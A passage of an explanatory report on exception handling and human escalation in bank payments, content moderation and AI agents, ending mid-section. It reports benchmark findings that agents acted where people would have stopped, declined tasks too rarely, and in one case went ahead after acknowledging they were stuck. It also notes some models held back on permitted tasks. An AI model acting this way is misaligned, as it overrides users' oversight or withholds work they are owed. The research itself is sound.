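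Payments have the same gap, and American law partly allows it. If the firm pays the fraudster's copied invoice by wire, the payment order contains the real supplier's name and the fraudster's account number. Both are valid, but they belong to different people. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on which states base their commercial law, covers this situation. Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 4A.207* reproduces the Texas version, under which the receiving bank may generally rely on the account number if it does not know that the name and number identify different people, or if it processes the transfer fully automatically.

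According to Clements (2019) in *The Banking Law Journal*, the drafters did this to encourage banks to automate, which they wanted in order to save money and reduce human error. Clements recommends the provision to banks as a defence in lawsuits over email fraud. A fair argument for the rule is that comparing names would stop many legitimate payments over a misspelling or a trading name. But the rule also lets a bank leave out a useful check without bearing the loss.

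The amount can be wrong in the same way. If a clerk means to send $1,000 and types $10,000, the order is complete and consistent, and it passes unless it exceeds a limit or the customer's balance.

None of these errors lowers the straight-through rate. If 300 of a bank's 10,000 payments fail a check and the other 9,700 go through, the rate is 97%, even if ten of the 9,700 went to the wrong account.

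### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Sending a case to a person also adds risks. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. The Financial Times reported the error in February 2025, citing an internal account of the event and two people familiar with it, and The Irish Times carried the report as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

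Citigroup's error began in mid-March, when a filter for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totalling $280 on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

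No money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune (2025) that a payment of this size could not have gone out, and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

The filter and the decision to clear the payments both seem to have worked. The problem arose when the cleared payments were returned to the ordinary path, on equipment that few people knew well. Checking by a second person, the usual safeguard for manual entry, also failed, even though the amount should have been hard to overlook. A program that compared the typed amount with the original payments would have caught the error immediately.

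This complicates the threshold calculation for invoices, which assumed that a wrong decision costs the same whether a machine or a clerk makes it. If Citigroup's system had wrongly let the four payments through, the bank would have risked $280, plus any penalty for a real sanctions breach. Entering them by hand created an $81 trillion error in the bank's ledger. A firm that counts only wages as the cost of escalation will therefore escalate too many small cases, because it ignores manual errors that can exceed the value of the case.

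Citigroup concluded that it should continue to eliminate manual processes and automate its controls. That would have helped here, although the employee was typing only because an automated process had failed to release cleared payments. It is hard to say how often such errors happen. An internal report listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 the year before, but nothing links the others to exception queues, and American banks do not have to report near misses to regulators.

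### AI agents in the repair queue

Some banks now use AI agents to handle exceptions. BNY's agents, which it calls "digital employees", have logins and human managers. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) lists payment remediation, the repair of faulty payments, among their jobs.

BNY first tried robotic process automation for its payment corrections. Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in the bank's operations, told Microsoft that the robots needed a script for every screen. The bank's mix of old and new systems kept breaking the scripts, and maintaining them took so much effort that "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

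Lewis's team and BNY's engineers then built an agent that reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to decide, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. By Lewis's account, validations that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds. Open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%.

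BNY has thus divided the work on its exceptions by step. The agent reads, searches and corrects, and a person approves the result. UiPath's robots do not retry an item with missing data because the same data would fail again, but BNY's agent can look for the missing data elsewhere, so the item may still be fixable.

When the agent looks elsewhere for missing data, well-formed errors become a problem again. A payment without a country code fails validation and stops. If the agent chooses the wrong York, the payment has a valid country code and passes every automatic check, so only the reviewer can catch the error. If the agent repairs 2,000 payments a day and picks the wrong country in 1% of them, the reviewers have to find 20 wrong payments among 1,980 good ones that look just as finished.

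Lewis's evidence deserves some weight because she runs the system and can compare it with the robots it replaced. But Microsoft, which published her account, supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, and the article includes no error rate for the agent's corrections. It is also unclear from the article whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they don't, and reviewers need two minutes for each payment, the time saved is closer to half than to nine tenths.

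The article mentions that reviewers sent some of the agent's work back. BNY's team attributed this to the reviewers' habits from the old way of working, not to mistakes by the agent. The team may be right, but it was responsible for the agent, and a bank that discounts reviewers' objections loses one of its few measures of the agent's errors.

The research firm Forrester, whose analysts worked with BNY for months, gives a somewhat more independent account. Its *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the payment agents identify problems in stuck transactions in minutes instead of hours, including some that people miss. BNY logs each action and the agent's stated reason for it, so an investigator can later reconstruct why a payment went to one York and not another. Forrester's figures still appear to come from the bank, and they measure how fast the agents find problems, not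 how often their corrections are right.

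## Automatic removal and human review in content moderation

Unlike banks, which hold a payment until it passes their checks, social media platforms mostly publish a post at once and decide afterwards whether to take it down. Each post is a case, which a platform's software can close by removing the post or leaving it up, and either decision can be wrong. Human reviewers see only some of the doubtful posts and some of those that users complain about.

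Content moderation involves far more cases than any payment office handles. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and Meta removed less than 1% for breaking its rules. If Meta removed one billion pieces, a 1% error rate would mean ten million wrong removals.

### How a post moves through the system

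When someone uploads a picture to Facebook, Meta can first compare it with its Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes how the banks work in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta converts each banked item into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for matches in what users post. Depending on the bank, the system then deletes the copy, puts a warning screen over it or ignores it. The "ignore" banks hold harmless pictures, to stop the software from repeatedly removing them and reviewers from repeatedly looking at them. Matching works much like a scope rule, because a reviewer judges an image once and the system treats every copy the same way.

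If the picture matches nothing, classifiers score it. These models estimate, from earlier decisions, how likely a post is to break a particular rule. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and ranks less certain posts for reviewers. Meta cites unclear sentiment, complex language and context-dependent imagery as reasons for sending a post to a person. A post with a low score stays up, and nobody looks at it unless a user reports it. The invoice office used two thresholds in the same way.

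Meta ranks posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, not by when they arrived. Suppose one post is 90% likely to be an insult and 200 people will see it, while another is 30% likely to be a call to violence and 50,000 people will see it. If Meta counted a call to violence as ten times as harmful as an insult, the expected harm would be 0.9 × 1 × 200 = 180 for the first and 0.3 × 10 × 50,000 = 150,000 for the second. A reviewer would see the second post first, even though they would probably find nothing wrong with it. If posts arrive faster than reviewers can check them, those ranked lowest may never be reviewed.

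Software also sends each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta (2026) expects people to keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Besides its ordinary reviewers, Meta has an internal team of experts in applying its policies, which it plans to strengthen, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

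### Why context makes a post an exception

An Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image about the symptoms of breast cancer, with the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top and eight photographs, five of which showed nipples. Meta's rules allow nipples for educational or medical purposes, but a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) uses this as an example of removing too much. The classifier had correctly found nudity, but whether the rules allowed it depended on why the user had posted it.

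In other exceptions too, a harmless post contains the same content that raises a harmful post's score. A journalist who reports on a banned group has to name it, and a satirist may repeat a hateful opinion to mock it. A gay man who jokingly applies a slur to himself uses the same word as someone shouting it at him.

A score for likely violation therefore doesn't show whether context matters. Suppose 10,000 pictures show a bare breast, and 200 of them are medical. Like the invoice system that assigned 0.96 to everything, a classifier that gives every picture a score of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate the medical ones from the rest. Automatic removal above 0.95 would remove all 200 medical pictures, while a threshold of 0.99 would send all 10,000 pictures to reviewers. A blurred photograph might score 0.50 only because the image is too unclear to classify. A reviewer could settle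 that by looking closely, without knowing anything about the person who posted it. To find the posts that need judgement, the platform would also have to estimate how likely the surrounding facts are to change the decision.

After the breast cancer case, Meta improved its detection of text and other signs that a picture concerned the disease. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. That is a gain, though the figure doesn't show how many of those posts reviewers left up. The change also helps with only one kind of exception, and Meta made it after a user had appealed a removal to the Board.

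Automated systems that miss context also leave harmful posts up. A Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems missed both the reference to suicide and the user's self-description as transphobic, which was in the profile, not the post.

The author of a post often knows its context best, so Meta now lets people explain it when they appeal a removal. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten people who appealed used the option. Of those who did, one in five said they had meant to raise awareness and one in three said they were joking. Some were surely making excuses, but their explanations at least help a reviewer know what to ask about the post.

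Sending a post to a person helps only if that person is allowed to use judgement. In a case about Meta's allowance for news reporting, the company told the Oversight Board that it removes a post by default when the user's intention is unclear. It prefers that reviewers not infer intent, to reduce subjectivity and bias and keep the policies workable at scale. Two reviewers had wrongly removed the post in that case, and Meta could not explain why. Meta's approach probably makes reviewers more consistent, but it also gives up much of the benefit of human review.

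### One wrong entry in a matching bank

A single human mistake can lead to routine removals, as it did with a cartoon about the Colombian police. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment, which had only three views and no reports. A reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and the system deleted identical images, including old ones.

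The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, but this time under its rule on violence and incitement. Meta did not acknowledge that both decisions were wrong until the Oversight Board took up the case. In all, 215 users appealed removals of the same cartoon, and 210 of them (98%) succeeded.

Each of those 210 decisions restored one post and left the bank entry in place. The reviewers handled the appeals as separate cases, although all of them stemmed from the same mistaken entry. Meta had an alert for high numbers of successful appeals, and it reached an engineering team around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank. Meta also told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under this policy, but this evidently didn't prevent the error.

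Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams used and that it expected more to adopt. The breaker pauses a bank entry for staff review after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Even a simple version would have worked quickly in this case. If 5% of appeals about correctly banked images succeed, and the decisions are independent, the chance that the first five appeals about one such image all succeed is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Five successes in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the entry was wrong.

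Meta never let the Board publish how many copies of the cartoon it had removed, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. It also declined to publish error rates for its matching banks, broken down by content policy, arguing in part that later stages may correct earlier errors. They sometimes do, but in this case appeals corrected 210 removals, and the rest stood until the Board intervened.

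### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube normally has people check many of the videos that its software flags, and each quarter they find that millions of them don't break its rules. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic left it with far fewer reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either flag only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove more videos without a check. It chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy, particularly on violent extremism and child safety.

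The first two rows of the table use figures from YouTube's reports, as cited in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the numbers of appeals and restored videos. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

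| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Restored videos as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

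People appealed against almost the same share of removals as before, but 50% of their appeals succeeded, twice the earlier rate. The true error rate is hard to work out from these figures. At least 1.4% of removals were wrong, assuming the appeals were decided correctly. The rate for all removals was probably below 50%, because people who appealed probably had better grounds than those who didn't. YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that build up against an account, for removals that no person had reviewed. That was fair to users but gave them less reason to appeal, so some wrong removals probably went unchallenged.

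The extra errors reflect both the loss of reviewers and YouTube's deliberate decision to remove a wider range of videos at the same time, so the software is not responsible for all of the change. Software first detected 95% of the videos removed that quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), compared with over 87% a year earlier in YouTube's own figures. This popular measure of automation covers only how the company found the videos, and a platform could reach 95% while a person still approved every removal.

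Meta deliberately made a similar change in 2023, after the Hamas attack of October 7. For content from Israel and Gaza, it temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. The Oversight Board found that this caught more violations but also removed a great deal of content that broke no rule. In one case, the system removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on classifier scores and without human review.

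### Meta's narrower automatic enforcement

In January 2025 Meta narrowed its proactive moderation. It kept looking for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but for less severe violations it would rely more on users reporting a post before it acted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the amount of violating content people saw stayed largely unchanged for most types of violation.

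A halving of mistakes is weak evidence of better accuracy if removals also fell, because software that removes half as many posts and is wrong at the same rate makes half as many mistakes. Facebook acted on 366 million pieces of spam at the start of 2025, down from 730 million at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Action on hateful content fell to 3.4 million pieces, the lowest since 2018, while violent content and harassment increased.

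The policy limits which violations the software handles and relies on users to report the rest. This is sensible for insults and other minor violations, where wrong removals may do more harm than the posts. It works less well when the only people who see a post agree with it, since none of them will report it.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years, once the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models were handling about half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff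 with AI* also gives the figure of half, citing Axios, although the 90% in its title seems to refer to review work, not staff.

Posts in the middle band, which once went to human reviewers, so now have to be sorted again. A language model may interpret satire or slang better than an older classifier, but Meta still has to decide which posts the model should pass on to a person.

Meta's main evidence comes from internal tests, in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that there is no independent check of these figures, and that it is unclear what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered.

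Even if the 13% figure is right, the model could still do worse than reviewers on exceptions. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 posts, of which 900 are routine and 100 depend on context. They get 5% of the routine posts and 15% of the others wrong, for a total of 60 errors. A model that gets 3% of the routine posts and 25% of the others wrong makes 52 errors, which is 13% fewer. But it makes 25 errors on the posts that depend on context, compared with the reviewers' 15. If Meta could identify those 100 posts and keep them with people, the total would fall to 42 errors, 10 fewer than if the model replaced the reviewers altogether.

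Meta employees told the Guardian anonymously in November 2026 that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. These accounts come from a few insiders at a company that is cutting jobs, and they include no error rates. Meta would have to publish its results by language and type of post to settle the matter, because an average across all posts wouldn't disprove the complaints.

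### The European rule on complaints

Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on user complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the moderation decision. Users can complain about a removal or a suspended account, and someone who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up.

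The rule does not apply to the first decision, so a platform may still remove a post automatically. Article 17 requires it to tell the user if it used automated means, and Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error.

In effect, the law treats every complaint as an exception and lets the user escalate it. This suits posts that depend on context, because the person who posted a medical picture or a joke knows something that the classifier's score left out. The law would also forbid automatic rejections like the one in the Al-Shifa case.

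The rule's effect depends on how the words "solely" and "supervision" are interpreted. A reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each complaint, confirm whatever a model recommended, and get through 1,440 in eight hours. It is debatable whether this would satisfy the law, but the user would get little more than a second automated decision. But a stricter rule that required a full review of every complaint would make people with a good case wait behind spammers.

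Users also can't easily tell whether a person was involved. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Infobae reports that 296 of the incidents had a reported appeal, that only 98 of those had a documented response, and that nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses. One group's log can't show how common such cases are, and this one covers many countries outside the EU.

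The rule also applies only to decisions that someone challenges. If users appeal against 3% of removals, roughly the share on YouTube in 2020, no one has to review the other 97%.

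## How well AI agents judge when to hand a case over

Unlike content classifiers, AI agents rarely sort cases by comparing a score with a set threshold. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on other systems, for example to search records, send messages or make payments. Each time it replies or uses a tool, it also chooses not to hand the case to a person. It may make that choice without estimating a probability or having been given a threshold.

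An agent can misjudge when to hand a case over because it misestimates how likely it is to be right, or because it applies the wrong threshold to a good estimate. In the invoice office, where the right threshold is 90%, suppose two agents each have a 70% chance of being right about an invoice. The first believes its chance is 95% and pays. The second correctly estimates 70% but pays because it treats anything above 55% as good enough. Both accept an expected loss of $12 to save $4 of a clerk's time. The first agent needs better information about its own errors, and the second needs to know what a wrong payment costs.

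### Eight models and four kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the two failures separately. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

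Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose between acting on it and escalating to a person. Most runs also included an accuracy signal, a sentence giving the success rate of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the signal, the researchers could see how each model's escalation rate changed with its likely accuracy, regardless of the model's own estimate of that accuracy.

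All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how much an error would have to cost, relative to an escalation, for that accuracy to be the right threshold.

| Model | Escalates half the time at an accuracy of | Right if an error costs |
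|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no amount |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no amount |

A figure above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above one half even for a model that is always right. In the invoice office, where an error costs as much as ten escalations, GPT-5-nano would come close to the right threshold by accident. GPT-5-mini would usually pay an invoice that it had a 70% chance of getting right. Llama 3.3 70B would send most of the easy invoices to the clerks.

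None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about costs in these runs. But an agent given no costs still applies some threshold, and a firm can't guess it from the model's size or maker. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same family, differ by 38 points. Replacing one with the other could suddenly multiply the cases in an exception queue or empty it, even if both models were equally accurate.

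### What the models believed about their accuracy

To find each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal and looked at how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of loans both without a signal and with one that put accuracy at 85%, they inferred that its implicit estimate was 85%.

The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of a model and a group of similar cases. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while the inferred estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral greatly overestimated its accuracy but also used a very cautious threshold. These two errors partly offset each other, so correcting only one could make its decisions worse.

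GPT-5-mini's average calibration hides large errors on individual groups of cases. On average, its inferred estimate of its own accuracy was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A firm using it for both jobs would get too many loans and too few comments in its review queue.

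The method wrongly assumes that every change in the escalation rate is a change in confidence. A model may also escalate loans because it treats lending as a decision for a person. The fifth task suggests that this happens. When asked whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the signal made little difference. So GPT-5-mini's 38-point gap on loans may partly reflect a tendency to leave lending decisions to people rather than low confidence in its own accuracy.

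### Teaching a model when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' thresholds. They told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost. They also let the models reason longer before answering.

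| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither longer reasoning nor the cost statement helped Qwen much alone. With longer reasoning, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. The cost statement provided a reason for caution, but Qwen apparently needed the extra reasoning to apply it. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so the exact gains are uncertain, though an improvement of 17 or 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

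Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the lower-cost choice almost 100% of the time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually something between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well the model judged when to escalate. The tests used cost ratios from 2 to 50, which put the right threshold between 50% and 98%. A made-up figure of 80% leads to acting at a ratio of 2 and escalating at a ratio of 8 or more, whatever the case, and those choices were often right. At a ratio of 4,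 where the choice depends on the exact figure, the model scored between 48% and 68%.

Fine-tuning therefore fixed the threshold but left the estimate of accuracy as poor as before. An office using this method would have to supply the accuracy figure itself, perhaps from records of how often the agent had been right about similar invoices. It would have those records only if people had checked some of the agent's work.

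Other limits make the results hard to apply directly. Each task had two possible answers and a fixed, known penalty for error, whereas an agent handling a complaint can take dozens of actions, each with different consequences. The models were mostly small, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The cases were also complete from the start and could not change while the model worked.

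### Cases that become exceptions midway

A customer asks a furniture shop for a refund on a broken chair, which is a routine case. The AI agent finds the order, confirms the date and issues the refund. Then the customer mentions that the chair collapsed under her father, who is in hospital. The shop may now face an injury claim, and the agent may already have written something that sounds like an admission of fault.

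Some exceptions can't be detected at the start, so the agent has to decide again whether a case is routine whenever it learns something. If it makes 30 tool calls on a case and has an independent 99.5% chance of judging correctly at each one, it has only an 86% chance of finishing the case without a misjudgement. The chance of judging correctly is higher than that at most calls, but an agent may also make the same mistake repeatedly. Handing a case over late also creates more work, because the person taking over may have to undo what the agent has done.

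Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could usually solve and removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied a missing fact only if the question was about it.

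Most gaps showed up only after the agent had started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request.

The table gives the results on the database tasks. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
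|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These drops would be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks so that missing a single gap meant failure. Even an agent that noticed 90% of gaps would resolve all four in a typical task only about two thirds of the time. The last two columns are a better guide. Opus 4.6, the best model here, missed nearly four in ten gaps, and nearly half of its questions were unnecessary.

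The models also failed for different reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly didn't notice that anything was missing and continued with a wrong belief. Claude often did notice but continued anyway. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of alignment with the task, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer. Much like the two invoice agents, the GPT models misjudged their chances of success, while Claude judged its chances fairly well but still went ahead.

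Training also helped with this. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. The held-out test had only 30 tasks of each kind, and all of them contained gaps, so it could not show whether the model avoids asking questions when nothing is missing, as an agent in a real office must.

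### Escalation as a stopping problem

An agent that can escalate at any point has to decide when to stop as well as whether to. Shaikh treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which gathering more evidence uses resources and the decision-maker must choose when to act.

Shaikh's small model, which can pass a query to the larger one at any step, keeps a running estimate of its chance of success. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of how often it appears in successes to how often it appears in failures. If an agent starts with a 90% chance, its odds are 9 to 1. Evidence that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance. Further evidence that is three times as common in failures cuts them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

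Shaikh proves that waiting for more evidence doesn't, on average, raise an agent's estimate of its chance of being right, but the evidence can still lower the expected cost considerably. Suppose the invoice agent has an 80% chance of being right. Paying the invoice now has an expected cost of $8, and escalating costs $4. The agent can also spend five cents searching old orders. Two times in three, the search will raise its chance to 99%, and otherwise it will lower it to 42%, so the average stays at 80%. The agent pays after a good result, at an expected cost of $0.40, and escalates after a bad one, for $4. Searching first therefore costs about $1.65 on average, less than half the cost of escalating immediately.

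Shaikh also proves that the best policy at each step is a threshold on this estimate, though the threshold can change between steps. In the simulation, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the query and jumped to 0.75 at the final step. While more evidence was coming, with almost no penalty for gathering it, the small model did best to escalate only if it was nearly certain to fail. The proof assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent among queries with the same eventual outcome, which Shaikh acknowledges isn't true of real text.

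The test on real models was much narrower. A small coding model attempted 257 programming tasks and could hand any of them to a larger model from the same family. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. The small model escalated 37% of the tasks based on signs of uncertainty in the words it was generating, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together the two solved 74.7% while generating slightly less text than the small model did alone. When the small model had to finish every answer before escalating the doubtful ones, reaching the same accuracy took about 40% more text than the small model generated alone. Shaikh counted a word from the larger model the same as one from the smaller, which understates the cost of escalating.

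The small model's early estimates of whether it would succeed were close to chance. Given one task it would solve and one it would fail, its estimates ranked them correctly 51% of the time at the start and 76% at the end. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, it appeared equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so escalating those tasks could not have helped.

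The experiment used a fixed threshold instead of the changing one that Shaikh proved to be best, so that part of the theory remains untested. It also involved no people. A larger model can take over immediately from a written summary, while a clerk may not reach the case until the next morning.

The model's biggest omission, for agents that take actions, is the harm they can do by continuing. In the model, continuing has almost no downside because only a wrong final answer does harm, so an agent can safely keep gathering evidence. That is true of searching old orders, but not of sending an email or deleting a file. An agent about to take a step like that should compare the downside of escalating with the harm the step could do.

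### Judging an action and taking it

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario described a user's instruction and one proposed action, and the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed mainly in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

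Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the scenarios where most of the students would have stopped, Claude Opus 4.8 in 40%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most careful of the ten models, in 20%. All ten also held back in roughly 20% to 30% of the scenarios where the students would have acted. The students disagreed with one another fairly often, so these figures are rough.

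Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to when only judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students more than any other model, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question.

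The two set-ups differed in several ways, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop. In the tasks, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. A model might also have had less need to ask because it chose a milder action, but this seems to explain little of the gap. The models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of the tasks, and two reviewers who checked a sample of those calls judged that about 95% carried out the intended action.

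A firm that tests an agent by showing it cases and asking whether it would escalate may therefore think the agent much more reliable than its customers will find it. The result also depends on the test's wording: asking the same question in five equivalent formats changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points, although the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points. Three of the models followed written rules almost perfectly, so these failures mostly occur where nobody has stated a rule.

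*AgentAbstain* (2026) also found that agents act too readily. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline. An agent that always acts would get no pair entirely right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Gemini 3 Flash carried out 91.7% of the tasks it should have, but declined only 43.6% of those it should have declined. The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved looking up information, although a wrong change usually does more damage.

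Agents that do ask compete for the time of the people who answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a procurement manager with several agents, each handling a different purchase. If a specification is missing, an agent can search earlier orders or ask the manager. A search takes time and may fail, but a successful one leaves the manager more attention for the other agents. The right choice for one agent therefore depends on what the others need. The paper also finds that giving an agent more work it can do without the missing information can make it ask sooner, presumably because it has something to do while it waits. Keeping agents busy could therefore lengthen the manager's queue of questions.

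### How often Claude Code stops to ask

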